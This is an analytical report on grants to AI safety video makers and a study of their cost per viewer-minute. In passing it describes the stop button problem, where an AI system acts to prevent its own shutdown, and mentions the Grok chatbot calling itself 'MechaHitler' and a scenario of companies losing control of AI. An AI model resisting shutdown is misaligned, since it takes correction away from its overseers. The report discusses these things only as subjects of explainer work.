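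Open Philanthropy said the 2021 money was for videos about AI and AI risk "as well as other topics" related to rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology, and it used the same description in 2023 and 2024. A video about aliens fits that description, at least loosely, so such videos don't show that the studio ignored the terms of its grants. The description sets no minimum share for AI, so it would be wrong to treat the whole $4.4 million as money spent on explaining AI risk.

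Open Philanthropy's descriptions don't specify a number of videos either. A donor can use public figures to work out roughly what the studio cost per month, but can't tell what it was supposed to deliver. A delayed script could also cost the studio much more than it cost Miles, because the studio would still have to pay its nine animators while they waited.

### Selling animation to others

In 2024 the studio began offering its services to outside clients, who could hire it for a whole video or for a single stage, such as storyboarding, character design, animation or editing. It also sold writing, including explainers, screenplays and research summaries. When someone asked whether it would focus on commercial studios, industry or charities, Writer said it wasn't committing to any niche for now.

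Client work could help with the main weakness of a studio that depends on grants. Animators need wages every month, but Rational Animations had gone from one large grant to the next, and at least once it could see funding only a few months ahead. Client work could keep the team together between grants. It could also take time away from videos about AI, and donors might then be paying to maintain a team that was partly working for someone else. The studio's earnings from client work aren't public, so it is hard to say which effect has been larger.

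The February 2024 grant was for two years, so it should have run out around February 2026, and it isn't clear what replaced it. Even at its reduced size, the grant was worth about $63,000 a month. To replace it with client work, the studio would have to earn that much after paying the costs of that work.

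## Did the Survival and Flourishing Fund pay for explainer channels?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not appear to have made a grant to Rational Animations or to Robert Miles's YouTube channel. It did support AISafety.info, the website Miles was helping to build, and it gave money to the LTFF while the LTFF was paying him. The SFF grants that look most like video funding went to HitRecord, a company founded by the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and it isn't clear what he made with them.

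### What SFF's list leaves out

Neither Rational Animations nor Miles's channel appears in any column of the public list kept by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which runs from the third quarter of 2019 to the main round of 2026. SFF had plenty of money to give. The round totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, added to those for 2025 and 2026, come to more than $200 million.

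SFF lists only the applicants it recommends, so the gap doesn't show that its evaluators disliked explainer videos. Miles and the studio may never have applied.

The list is also incomplete for the second half of 2023. That round's total included $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own evaluators. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, ran Lightspeed, and *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* names Jaan Tallinn as the programme's main funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published a table of both programmes' grants, but dozens of Lightspeed's recipients are missing from the main list. They seem to be those for which SFF hadn't yet recorded a receiving charity.

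Rational Animations isn't in the fuller table either, so SFF's published grants don't account for the roughly $1.2 million missing from the studio's known funding. Tallinn could still have given money privately, which these records wouldn't show.

Two organisations that make videos alongside other work appear on the main list. 80,000 Hours, which runs AI in Context, has seven entries between 2019 and 2024, totalling $712,000. The Future of Life Institute, which produces a podcast, has six from 2019 and 2020, totalling $640,000. All thirteen are for general support, so none is clearly for video.

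### The money for AISafety.info

SFF probably came closest to funding Miles directly with a $97,000 Lightspeed grant listed as "Miles AI Safety Info". "Miles" is very likely Robert Miles, given his work on the site and the fact that many names in that table combine a surname with a project. For example, "Payor Alignment Research" is presumably the work of James Payor, who appears under his full name in later SFF rounds.

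The same table also lists $99,000 for "Stampy's AI Safety Info" (Stampy is an older name for the project). These could be two applications for different parts of the work. The table still gives the purpose of both grants as "TBD", pending an announcement that Lightspeed seems never to have made. Some of the $97,000 may have paid for Miles's time or for videos, but the name suggests it was for the website.

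| Round | Name in SFF's records | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, through Lightspeed | Miles AI Safety Info | $97,000 |
| 2023, through Lightspeed | Stampy's AI Safety Info | $99,000 |
| 2024 | AI Safety Info | $60,000 |
| 2026 | AISafety Info | $30,000 |
| 2026 | AISafety Info (second entry) | $132,000, plus a matching pledge of up to $26,000 |

These grants total $418,000 before the matching pledge, more than the LTFF's five grants to Miles combined. The main list includes only $222,000 of that, a little over half.

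The $418,000 can't be added to Miles's own funding, because AISafety.info has other contributors and SFF's records don't show who was paid. Miles's last LTFF grant covered his continuing work on the site, but SFF's 2026 entries don't name him, so he may have had a smaller role by then or none. Ashgro is the receiving charity for SFF's 2024 and 2026 grants and also administered Miles's last LTFF grant. This is weak evidence that the SFF money went to him, because Ashgro does the same for AI Safety Camp and many other projects.

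SFF's 2026 list includes $150,000 for AISafety.com, and counting it as money for the similarly named AISafety.info would further inflate the total. AISafety.com belongs to Alignment Ecosystem Development, the nonprofit whose LTFF grant helped Miles indirectly. The SFF money was for the nonprofit's general support.

### SFF money inside the LTFF

SFF also supported Miles indirectly by giving money to the LTFF. Its list shows grants to the fund of $675,000 and $1,417,000 in 2021, and $692,000 in the second half of 2023. The two 2021 grants don't overlap, since they come from separate rounds with separate totals.

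The 2023 figure is too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's fuller table lists $564,000 for the LTFF from the fund's own round and $197,659 from Lightspeed, or $761,659 in total. Lightspeed awarded its money in two instalments, and the main list evidently leaves out the first, $69,600. With that included, the LTFF was due about $2.85 million from the three rounds.

This money can't have paid for Miles's first two stipends, worth $99,000, because the LTFF awarded them in 2019 and 2020. The first stipend that could have included SFF money is the $82,000 one from January 2022.

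That grant was the hardest to confirm from the LTFF's own reports, but another source appears to mention it. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* lists $82,000 for Miles, as a year's salary to make videos and podcasts about AI safety and build a community for newcomers. Other grants on that list match SFF's records to the dollar, such as $524,000 for the Fund for Alignment Research. SFF has no matching entry for Miles, so this is almost certainly the LTFF grant, and it did pay for videos.

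The LTFF paid out $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal and colleagues. If that included all of SFF's 2021 money, SFF supplied about 17 percent of the total, and a proportional share of Miles's $82,000 would be about $14,000. SFF's true share was probably lower, because the LTFF must have spent some of that money in 2021.

But this is only a way of dividing up pooled money. SFF gave the money for the LTFF's general support, and nobody recorded which donor's dollars went to which grantee. The share is also a poor guide to what would have happened without SFF. A fund with 17 percent less money would probably reject its weakest applications rather than cut every grant by 17 percent. The LTFF thought highly of Miles, so he would probably have received the full $82,000 anyway. On that view, SFF's money paid for projects that the LTFF liked less, and Miles got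 little or none of it.

SFF money did not reach Rational Animations by a similar route. SFF recommended $699,000 for the EA Infrastructure Fund in the second half of 2021, after the fund had made its $30,000 grant to the studio in April.

### HitRecord

SFF lists two 2024 grants to HitRecord, of $700,000 and $500,000. Together they are about four times what the LTFF paid Miles for his own work over five years. HitRecord is best known as an online platform where people collaborate on films, music and writing. Both grants went to HitRecord AI Safety Project LLC and are listed as general support.

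HitRecord's grants came from the Initiative Committee, which SFF set up in 2024 to make grants without waiting for applications, and not from the S-Process. By the amounts on SFF's list, the committee gave away about $16.6 million that year, all of it Tallinn's money, and HitRecord received about 7 percent. An explainer channel couldn't have applied for this money. SFF told people who wanted to propose a grant that the S-Process, combined with speculation grants, was probably still the most efficient route.

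Neither SFF nor HitRecord seems to have published what the $1.2 million paid for. Gordon-Levitt has since become a prominent campaigner on AI. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* describes a September 2025 video for the *New York Times* opinion section in which he attacked Meta over chatbots that form intimate relationships with children. He was also about to direct a thriller about AI. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Acclaimed Actor, Filmmaker, and Entrepreneur Joseph Gordon-Levitt Joins 2025 Utah AI Summit* (2025) announced that he would speak about innovation and basic safety standards, particularly for children. In early 2026, he posted a short video on a Utah child safety bill in his newsletter, *Joe's Journal*, along with a conversation of more than an hour with the director Daniel Kwan about AI and creative workers.

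Nothing public connects any of this to the grants, though a project funded in 2024 might well appear a year or so later. Most of it is campaigning or conversation, and much of it concerns children and artists rather than the catastrophic risks that Miles explains. HitRecord may have made something else with the money, or developed a project that never came out. Until someone publishes an account of what the grants funded, a donor can't compare them, even roughly, with the money for Miles or Rational Animations.

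### Dustin Moskovitz joins the 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names only Tallinn as a donor for that year's round, and he was again the only donor named in 2025. Other donors had taken part earlier, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Future of Life Institute, but none of them was also paying for Rational Animations. A video maker turned down by Open Philanthropy could apply to SFF for money from a different source.

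That changed in 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz was listed with Tallinn as a donor in about 60 percent of the main round's entries. Each of these entries gives two amounts, presumably in the same order as the donors' names. If so, Moskovitz's share was about $29 million of the $63.64 million total. The two men split the AISafety.info grants evenly, at $81,000 each before the matching pledge. Other grants were split much less evenly. Dovetail, for example, was due $19,000 from Tallinn and $1 million from Moskovitz.

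Video makers now have more money available but fewer independent sources of it. The LTFF has closed, and Moskovitz funds both Good Ventures and nearly half of SFF's main round. A studio with grants from Coefficient Giving and SFF might appear to have two separate backers when most of the money came from Moskovitz. If he lost interest in video, both grants could shrink.

Coefficient Giving's and SFF's decisions are still partly separate. A channel that fails to persuade Coefficient Giving's staff could still receive Moskovitz's money through SFF if one evaluator there strongly supported it and he was willing to defer to that evaluator.

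SFF's matching pledges are partly meant to reduce this kind of dependence. Their aims include a wider mix of donors and more independent grantees, according to *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. A channel with loyal viewers might benefit from a pledge if SFF counted viewers' contributions as outside donations. A studio that needs tens of thousands of dollars a month would probably have to find another large donor.

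Lightcone Commons, a newer platform from the organisers of Lightspeed, may help with that. Its evaluators can recommend any organisation, including one that hasn't applied, and donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving in that round. Donors don't have to commit money before seeing the applications, which might attract people who have never funded AI safety. How much this adds for video makers depends on which donors join. If most of the money came from Tallinn and Moskovitz, applicants would just have a third way to apply to the same two donors.

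Even Tallinn and Moskovitz may not be fully independent sources of funding. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's wealth depends heavily on how well AI companies do. A crash in those companies' value could then cut both donors' giving at once, so a studio that lost one donor's money might not be able to turn to the other to cover its monthly wages. One commenter on Chen's questions was less worried, because money for AI safety might matter less if AI had stalled.

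## Which other video makers did these funders support?

Open Philanthropy committed about $9.9 million to Kurzgesagt, Should We Studio and Gaëtan Selle between December 2021 and October 2023. That is more than three times what it awarded Rational Animations, yet none of the six stated grant purposes mentions AI. AI in Context, the channel run by 80,000 Hours, makes videos almost entirely about AI, but no known grant was made to it by name.

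| Recipient | Date | Amount | Legal form | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzgesagt | December 2021 | €2,413,800 (about $2.65 million) | Contract | Videos on effective altruism and the long-run future, and translations |
| Gaëtan Selle | December 2021 | $50,000 | Contract | Videos in French about longtermism |
| Should We Studio | January 2022 | $2,320,000 | Grant | Animated videos introducing effective altruism |
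| Kurzgesagt | March 2022 | €2,658,344 (about $2.98 million) | Contract | Short videos for platforms like TikTok |
| Kurzgesagt | May 2023 | €1,600,000 (about $1.7 million) | Contract | Videos on effective altruism and the long-run future |
| Should We Studio | October 2023 | $245,000 | Grant | Animated videos introducing effective altruism |

About 80 percent of this money came in the four months from December 2021 to March 2022, when the FTX Future Fund was also starting to make grants. Both 2023 awards, made after FTX collapsed, were much smaller than the ones they followed.

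### Kurzgesagt

Kurzgesagt, a German YouTube channel and design studio, makes animated videos on science and other subjects. It already had millions of subscribers in 2021, so Open Philanthropy was paying to present its topics to an existing audience, whereas with Rational Animations it was helping to build a new one.

Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* describes the first contract, which ran for two years. The contract funded new videos and translations of old ones, but the split isn't public. Open Philanthropy originally converted the same number of euros to $2,855,224, about $205,000 more than the current figure. The two totals imply exchange rates of about 1.18 and 1.10 dollars to the euro, so staff probably did the conversions on different dates.

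The largest contract restricted topics the least. According to Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content*, only "some" of the short videos had to deal with effective altruism or humanity's long-run future, so the rest could presumably be about anything. Open Philanthropy didn't publish a reason, but it may have thought that Kurzgesagt needed popular videos to build a following on TikTok before its more serious ones could get much attention. The third contract had the same stated topics as the first, and Open Philanthropy didn't mention short videos or translation when describing it.

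Open Philanthropy's contracts with Kurzgesagt may well set the number of videos, the subjects and the deadlines. The public descriptions omit these details, so outsiders can't tell whether Kurzgesagt delivered what it promised. Open Philanthropy may also have hired other video makers under contracts it never announced.

The only public estimate of the output comes from a funding applicant on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects directly. The applicant, who was using Kurzgesagt as a benchmark for a much cheaper project, estimated that Open Philanthropy paid Kurzgesagt roughly $2 million a year for around ten videos on topics related to effective altruism, "very broadly defined", which works out at about $200,000 per video. The estimate leaves out translations and short videos, so the true cost per video was probably lower.

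Nobody seems to have counted how many of these videos were about AI. At least one from the period, promoting the book *What We Owe the Future*, was about the long-run future more broadly. It would be a mistake to count all $7.3 million as spending on explaining AI risk, but leaving it out could also be misleading. If a tenth of it went to videos about AI, that would be about $730,000, more than twice what the LTFF paid Robert Miles for his own work.

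### Should We Studio

Open Philanthropy granted Should We Studio $2,320,000 over two years (*Should We Studio — Video Production*), through the same kind of open call for outreach projects that first funded Rational Animations. Elizabeth Cox, the studio's chief executive, had written and edited scripts at TED-Ed, which makes short educational animations. She had wanted for some time to make a series about the ethics of new technologies, but she told Davis (2024), in *Elizabeth Cox Confronts the Weird, Wacky, and Wild of STEM in 'Ada'*, that she worked out nearly all of its form after securing the funding.

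The result was *Ada*, a series of five episodes, each about 11 minutes long. Its heroine is a young library assistant who imagines possible futures. The episodes cover surviving an apocalypse, paying people to donate a kidney, artificial wombs, AI, and wiping out a species such as the mosquito.

One episode in five was about AI. If the two grants paid only for *Ada*, and the studio had no other income, each episode cost about $513,000, or roughly $47,000 a minute. The cost per episode would also be a fair estimate of what Open Philanthropy spent on explaining AI through this studio.

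Cox has described the AI episode in two rather different ways. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she had wanted to show a "boring apocalypse", in which people have good intentions and use AI for mundane things, and everything goes wrong anyway. She had in mind people who knew a little about AI safety and doubted some of its claims. To Davis, she said she hoped the episode would encourage artists who were worried about AI, and show them that it was a tool that had to work for them. One film can do both, but only the first aim has much to do with catastrophic risk. TED-Ed's title for the episode is closer to that aim, judging by BetaSeries' *Can we actually control superintelligent AI?*

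Each episode moves between Ada's real life and her imagined future. In the first episode, the team used 3D computer animation for her real life and drew the imagined future by hand, frame by frame. By the end of that episode they were far behind schedule and over budget, so they switched the imagined future to 3D, which meant redesigning and rebuilding all its characters while work on the next episodes continued. Cox told 80,000 Hours that they couldn't be sure the change had worked until about two-thirds of the way through the third episode, which was running slightly under budget. She admitted that the team had chosen hand drawing partly because they loved the craft.

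The studio had about 12 regular staff and needed another 25 to 30 people for *Ada*. Even so, Cox was writing scripts, directing, raising money and managing the company. She tried out several writers but couldn't find anyone who was right for the series.

Cox released *Ada* through TED-Ed's YouTube channel because she didn't want to start a new one. She thought that getting viewers without an existing following was much harder than most people imagine, and that a series could easily get buried on a streaming service such as Netflix. TheTVDB's *How to survive the apocalypse* (2025) dates the first episode to 30 January 2025, and its *Which species would you get rid of?* (2025) dates the last to four weeks later. Using TED-Ed's channel gave the series an audience, but viewers who subscribed after watching an episode were subscribing to TED-Ed, so Should We Studio would have to find a partner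 again for its next series.

Should We Studio may not make another series. Open Philanthropy described its $245,000 award to the studio in October 2023 as an "exit grant", according to Longterm Wiki's *Should We Studio — Video Production (2023)*. Funders use the term for a last payment that gives an organisation time to find other money or wind down. At the rate of the first grant, this one would last about two and a half months.

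Open Philanthropy made that decision more than a year before the public could watch *Ada* online, so poor viewing figures can't have been the reason. Staff may have disliked what they had seen of the series, or the funder's priorities may have changed. *Ada* later won best animated series at two festivals. It isn't clear whether the studio found another large donor or has made anything since.

### Three videos in French

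Open Philanthropy's *Gaëtan Selle — Videos About Longtermism* covers the smallest of the six awards. Longtermism is the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the far future. Selle is a filmmaker who co-founded The Flares, a French non-profit with a YouTube channel about the future of humanity. In *French 2D explainer videos on longtermism*, he explained that Open Philanthropy wanted material related to effective altruism in major languages other than English.

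Selle agreed to make three animated videos and published all three after about a year. He is the only one of these recipients for whom the number of videos promised and the number delivered are both public. He wrote and produced the videos, and worked with an animator, a composer who also did the sound, and a voice actor.

The videos cost about $16,700 each, roughly a thirtieth as much as an episode of *Ada*. They may have been much shorter or simpler, and their audience was bound to be smaller than Kurzgesagt's. But $50,000 was a cheap way to find out whether a presenter could do the work. Open Philanthropy could have tested Should We Studio the same way, by paying for one episode before committing $2.32 million. Cox's team would still have discovered the problem with hand drawing, with far less money at stake.

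### The LTFF's missing video game

The LTFF also funded at least one attempt to explain AI safety in another medium, awarding Lone Pine Games $100,000 in July 2022 for a video game about the stop button problem. The problem is that an AI system pursuing a goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Miles had already explained it in two videos in 2017. Almost two years after the award, *Review of past grants* reported no sign of the game.

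The fund manager who had evaluated the application replied that the grant looked bad in retrospect, though the developer might still publish something. Money had been so plentiful in 2022 that good projects were hard to find. But the manager defended taking the risk, since most early-stage software projects produce nothing and $100,000 would pay for only a few months of a good engineer's time at market rates.

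Someone else at the fund believed the developer had put in the agreed hours. The LTFF had paid without waiting for results at each stage. It would probably set conditions if it made a similar grant again, although agreeing on them could double the time it took to evaluate an application.

This is a reasonable excuse for a fund that mostly makes small grants, but a much weaker one for a grant of several million dollars, since a few extra weeks of staff time would cost very little in comparison.

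### AI in Context

80,000 Hours launched AI in Context, a video channel presented by Aric Floyd, in July 2025. The charity had published articles, newsletters and long podcasts for more than a decade. Chana and Floyd wrote in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that the charity now needed video as well, and that the channel would cover the risks of transformative AI and what people could do about them.

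80,000 Hours pays for the channel out of its general budget, so what is known about the cost comes from the charity itself.

The first video presents *AI 2027*, a scenario in which, within a few years, companies build AI systems far more capable than people and lose control of them. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* reports that, according to Floyd, the video cost about $126,000, including $50,750 in direct costs and about $75,200 in staff time. A few months later, 80,000 Hours put the total at about $160,000 in *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two videos*.

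The direct costs are almost the same in both versions, so the difference must come from how the charity valued staff time. The team worked about 450 hours on the video. If both totals cover the same hours, the charity valued an hour at about $167 in the first version and $244 in the second. Miles's last LTFF stipend of $71,000 comes to roughly $35 an hour for a full-time year. At that rate, the same video would have cost about $66,000. Comparisons between AI in Context and a solo presenter therefore depend heavily on how the evaluator values each person's time.

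The second video is about the time Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, started calling itself "MechaHitler". Before the final figures were in, 80,000 Hours wrote in *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi* that it expected direct costs of 1 to 1.8 times those of the first video. They came to about $64,000, or 1.3 times as much, mainly because the team filmed in the San Francisco Bay Area and spent more on travel and props. The charity's total of about $174,000 is less reliable than the one for the first video, because the team assumed that staff hours were about the same instead of counting them again.

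80,000 Hours had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025, it had 8.9 million views and had brought in about 197,000 subscribers, while the second had 2.7 million views and had brought in about 50,000. Both were gaining views much more slowly by then, but the first has since passed 10 million and the second 3 million.

80,000 Hours also gave the channel help that doesn't appear in its budget by promoting the first video in a newsletter to 500,000 people, which neither Miles nor Selle could have done. This probably mattered most in the first few days, when YouTube was still determining whom to show the video to. But it can't explain most of the views, because even if everyone on the mailing list had watched, they would have made up less than 6 percent of the total by December.

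80,000 Hours took roughly nine to eleven weeks to make each of its first two videos. Filming took about three days, and the outline and script took three to four weeks. Writing was the main reason the channel couldn't publish more often. The team was still rewriting both scripts at the last minute, so it had to do extra filming and voice recording. 80,000 Hours has been trying to hire writers, and gave itself much longer to write the third video.

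Rational Animations and Should We Studio both had trouble finding writers. Rational Animations got few usable scripts from its contest, and Cox couldn't find a writer to take over from her at Should We Studio. Both had enough money to make expensive-looking videos but were short of people who understood the ideas and could also tell a story, so a larger grant for animation wouldn't solve the problem.

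### Training new presenters

In 2025 Mox, a coworking and events space in San Francisco, proposed a fellowship to find new talent directly. It would pay twenty people to spend three months explaining AI safety full-time. Fellows could choose to make long videos, podcasts or short clips, and Mox wanted them to follow examples such as Miles and AI in Context.

Mox based its case on an estimate that each dollar spent on AI safety videos bought about two hours of viewing. That estimate presumably came from channels that already existed. Most people who start a channel never find much of an audience, and the estimate wouldn't include those who gave up early. A donor should expect less viewing per dollar from twenty beginners, unless the organisers are very good at choosing them.

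Austin Chen, who had worked on the cost-effectiveness study with Abramovitch, then started a smaller programme, the Frame Fellowship, with Akshyae Singh, a recent graduate. Singh credits Mox and Manifund with helping to get it started. The first call for applications, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered ten people eight weeks in San Francisco, with flights, housing, meals and a stipend.

This support may not have covered all costs. Shortly before the programme began, one person with a place on it asked donors on Manifund for help with travel, accommodation and basic living costs.

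Eleven fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, took part between January and March 2026. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (Singh, 2026) reports that they produced over 260 pieces of content in eight weeks, with an estimated 7 million views or more. That is about three pieces per person per week, so most must have been short clips. The pieces averaged around 27,000 views each, but a view of a clip may last only a few seconds, so this figure isn't comparable to views of Miles's much longer videos.

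Singh also reported that 60 percent of the fellows later got funding, contracts or partnerships from organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. This result is more useful than the view counts because it means other organisations were willing to pay for more of the fellows' work. But Singh was raising money for a second round at the time, and didn't say how large the payments were or how many of the fellows would have got them without the fellowship.

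The fellows thought eight weeks was too short, and most mentors had given only single sessions. The second round ran for ten weeks, from 7 September to 15 November 2026, with 14 fellows. It was also less of a beginners' course. *Meet the Fellows* lists a video journalist who had worked for the BBC and CNN, an award-winning investigative reporter, and two founders of media companies with about a million subscribers each. At least six of the 14 were due to make content with an AI safety organisation, such as the research training programme MATS, rather than build a channel entirely of their own.

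Recruiting experienced people should reduce the risk that fellows never find an audience. But experienced people have better-paid alternatives, so keeping them in AI safety after ten weeks may cost more. Frame doesn't seem to have published its budget or a full list of its donors, so it is unclear what each fellow cost or whether any of the money came from Coefficient Giving, the LTFF or SFF.

Selle was in the first round, and his case shows how little a fellowship does to secure a channel's finances. By 2026 The Flares had turned towards AI safety and had nearly 80,000 subscribers, but it had earned only about $500 in a year from YouTube and small donations. In *Expanding Francophone awareness of AI safety through The Flares*, Selle said he had made only one video essay in 2025, working part-time. He made five in the first months of 2026, thanks to Frame and a $6,000 grant from the Future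 of Life Institute that paid for one day of work a week over six months.

He then asked donors for $60,000 to work on the channel full-time for a year, the same daily rate as the Future of Life Institute's grant. He promised at least two video essays a month, along with podcast episodes. Without the money, he expected to go back to working part-time.

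## How much viewing did each dollar buy?

In the first public comparison of AI safety channels, the best ones got about six hours of viewing per dollar spent. Rational Animations and Robert Miles each got about half an hour, though the figure for Miles may be up to fifteen times too low.

Abramovitch and Chen (2025) published the comparison as *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, their first step towards a GiveWell for AI safety. In the Manifund version, Chen explained that he wanted better estimates of what the money achieved because AI safety videos were among the site's most popular projects and Manifund might support more of them.

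### How the study counted viewing and cost

The basic unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of video watched by one person. Abramovitch wrote a script that collected the length and views of every video on a channel. It multiplied the two, then took 33 percent of the result, because creators had told him that the average viewer watches about a third of a video. A 30-minute video with 100,000 views therefore counts as about a million viewer-minutes. When creators sent Abramovitch their own records, he used those instead.

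The 33 percent figure seems about right for long explainers. Viewers watched 29 percent of AI in Context's first video and 35 percent of its second, according to 80,000 Hours. Drew Spartz, who makes the explainer channel AI Species, put the figure for his videos at 30 to 35 percent after Abramovitch had guessed 50. Michaël Trazzi's most popular podcasts, by contrast, averaged only 12 percent.

Abramovitch counted the value of people's time as a cost, even if nobody paid them for it, and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors. Subtracting income makes sense for a donor, who only has to cover the shortfall, but it gives no usable result when there is no shortfall. Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, had cost about $500,000 over two years, half of it the host's salary, and had earned about the same amount. On those figures its net cost is zero and its viewing per dollar is infinite.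 Abramovitch avoided this by valuing the host's time more highly, which raised the cost to $750,000, so the podcast's place in the ranking depends on a salary that he chose.

The table below shows the results before quality adjustment. Michael Dickens, who commented on the study, calculated the views per dollar from its spreadsheet. He also published scores that combine views with minutes. The minutes in the table are estimates derived from those scores and from the known figures for Miles and for Trazzi's TikTok account, so most are accurate only to within about 10 percent.

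| Channel | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 360 | 36 |
| AI Species | 350 | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 245 | 23 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 170 | 35 |
| The AI Risk Network | 140 | 8 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi, YouTube) | 60 | 7 |
| Robert Miles | 32 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 30 | 5 |
| Doom Debates | 20 | 1 |
| Trazzi's TikTok account | 18 | 217 |

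AI in Context spent over $100,000 on a video when others were spending $10,000 to $20,000, and still ranked near the top. This surprised Chen, who had expected cheap, quickly made videos to do best.

A typical dollar bought much less than the two hours of viewing that Mox quoted in its fellowship proposal. The five channels whose budgets Abramovitch and Chen described in detail cost about $6.5 million in total. Rational Animations and Miles accounted for 83 percent of that, and each got about 30 minutes of viewing per dollar.

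### Adjusting for quality

A minute of viewing isn't worth the same whoever watches it and whatever they see, so Abramovitch multiplied each channel's minutes by three further numbers. The result is a quality-adjusted viewer-minute, or QAVM:

QAVM = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the world's population scores 1. People with more influence, more money or a better chance of working on the problem score higher. Abramovitch expected most audiences to score between 1 and 10, but suggested that an audience made up of only the US president might deserve a billion.
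- Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well the video gets its point across and how important that point is. The average Robert Miles video scores 1. If an evaluator would give up four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, that video scores 0.25.
- Qm is how well the message agrees with the evaluator's own aims, from −1 to 1. Someone who most wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety, and thinks a call to pause AI is half as useful, would give a video calling for a pause 0.5. A video arguing for the opposite of what the evaluator wants gets a negative score, so the more people watch it, the worse it does.

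Suppose a 12-minute video costs $4,000 and gets 100,000 views. If viewers watch 33 percent of it on average, that is 396,000 viewer-minutes, or 99 per dollar. If the video scores 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.8 for agreement, the combined multiplier is 1.6, which gives about 158 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) per dollar.

Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good AI safety channels produce about 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. For comparison, they estimated that paying people the average global income to watch videos would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting videos through YouTube's advertising system about 8. A Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about 8, or 24 if an American viewer counts as three average people.

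This comparison favors the channels, because their minutes are adjusted for all three quality scores and those of the alternatives mostly aren't. Abramovitch suggested income as a rough guide to audience quality, which would give the average American a score of about 7. If YouTube advertisements reached mainly Americans, their 8 minutes would become 56, and the channels would be three to five times better rather than twenty or more. But an advertisement watched for 15 seconds would presumably score very low for fidelity, and a donor would still have to pay to make it.

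Chen was more confident in the ranking than in the value of one QAVM. He thought that using a random person anywhere in the world as the baseline might inflate the numbers, since nearly everyone who watches YouTube is better off than such a person. A reader of the Manifund version objected to using Miles as the standard for fidelity, because he is one of the best, and suggested Anthropic's own videos instead. Either change, applied consistently, would multiply every score by the same amount and leave the ranking intact. It would alter the 150-to-300 figure, however, so that figure means little except in comparison with other videos scored the same way.

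### Robert Miles's two answers

Abramovitch's script counted 31.6 million viewer-minutes for Miles, and the study put his cost at $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar. His audience scored 12, the highest in the study. If his message scored 1 for agreement, he had about 380 QAVM per dollar, which is above the headline range.

In the comments, Miles disputed both numbers. YouTube's records showed 773,130 hours of viewing on his own channel, or 46.4 million minutes. He then had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, adapt Abramovitch's script to count viewing of his Computerphile videos, which gave another 97.3 million minutes. Excluding the early videos, which he thought were useful but not the result of any funding, the Computerphile figure was 74.8 million. He put his total funding at about $300,000.

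| Viewing counted | Viewer-minutes | Per dollar, at $1 million | Per dollar, at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own channel, study's estimate | 31.6 million | 32 | 105 |
| Own channel, YouTube's records | 46.4 million | 46 | 155 |
| Own channel and later Computerphile videos | 121.2 million | 121 | 404 |
| Own channel and all Computerphile videos about AI | 143.7 million | 144 | 479 |

With all of Miles's corrections, the estimate rises from 32 minutes per dollar to between 404 and 479, a factor of about 13 to 15. The higher figure would move him from seventh place to first.

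The correction for his own channel is the easiest to accept because it comes from YouTube's records, which show 47 percent more viewing than the script estimated. If the script covered all the same videos, people watched nearly half of each one, not a third. The Computerphile figure still uses the assumed third, so it could be too low as well.

Counting the Computerphile minutes against Miles's grants is harder to justify. Other people film, edit and publish Computerphile, and neither the $300,000 nor the $1 million figure includes their costs. Many of its subscribers would have watched another video about computers if Miles hadn't appeared. Including all the minutes credits the LTFF with an audience it mostly didn't pay for, though excluding them all probably undersells Miles as a communicator.

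Miles's $300,000 figure is also open to dispute because it leaves out his unpaid work. Eight years of his time at the study's rate would be worth $800,000. Using that figure, his own channel would have 58 minutes per dollar, compared with 155 if only the grants count. Either way, Miles did better than the study suggested, though probably not fifteen times better.

### Why Rational Animations came eighth

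Rational Animations had more views than any other channel in the study, between 20 and 24 million, but it had spent $4.4 million to get them, or about 20 cents per view. AI in Context spent less than 3 cents per view. Trazzi thought Rational Animations ranked eighth partly because its audience score was 4, compared with 12 for Miles. Abramovitch replied that its spending had already put it in eighth place before any adjustment for quality.

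He seems to be right. Using his first estimate of the studio's costs, about $3.5 million, would raise its figure from 30 minutes per dollar to about 37, which passes only Miles's original figure. Abramovitch also assumed that the studio's viewers watched 33 percent of each video. If they watched half, the figure would be about 45 minutes per dollar. With both changes, the studio would be roughly level with The Inside View in sixth place.

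Dickens thought counting minutes gave long videos too much credit, so he ranked the channels by views instead. Trazzi's TikTok account went from last to first, with six times as many views per dollar as the next channel. AI in Context, AI Species and the Future of Life Institute podcast followed, almost level. Rational Animations dropped to ninth, and it was also ninth on two averages of views and minutes.

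This ratio isn't enough to judge whether the studio was a bad purchase, because Open Philanthropy paid partly for videos on subjects other than AI. Abramovitch counted the whole channel's views and costs, so the ratio is consistent, but it doesn't show how much viewing the AI videos got for their share of the money. The studio's record on AI could be better than 30 minutes per dollar if one of those videos was much more popular than the films about aliens, or worse if the alien films were more popular.

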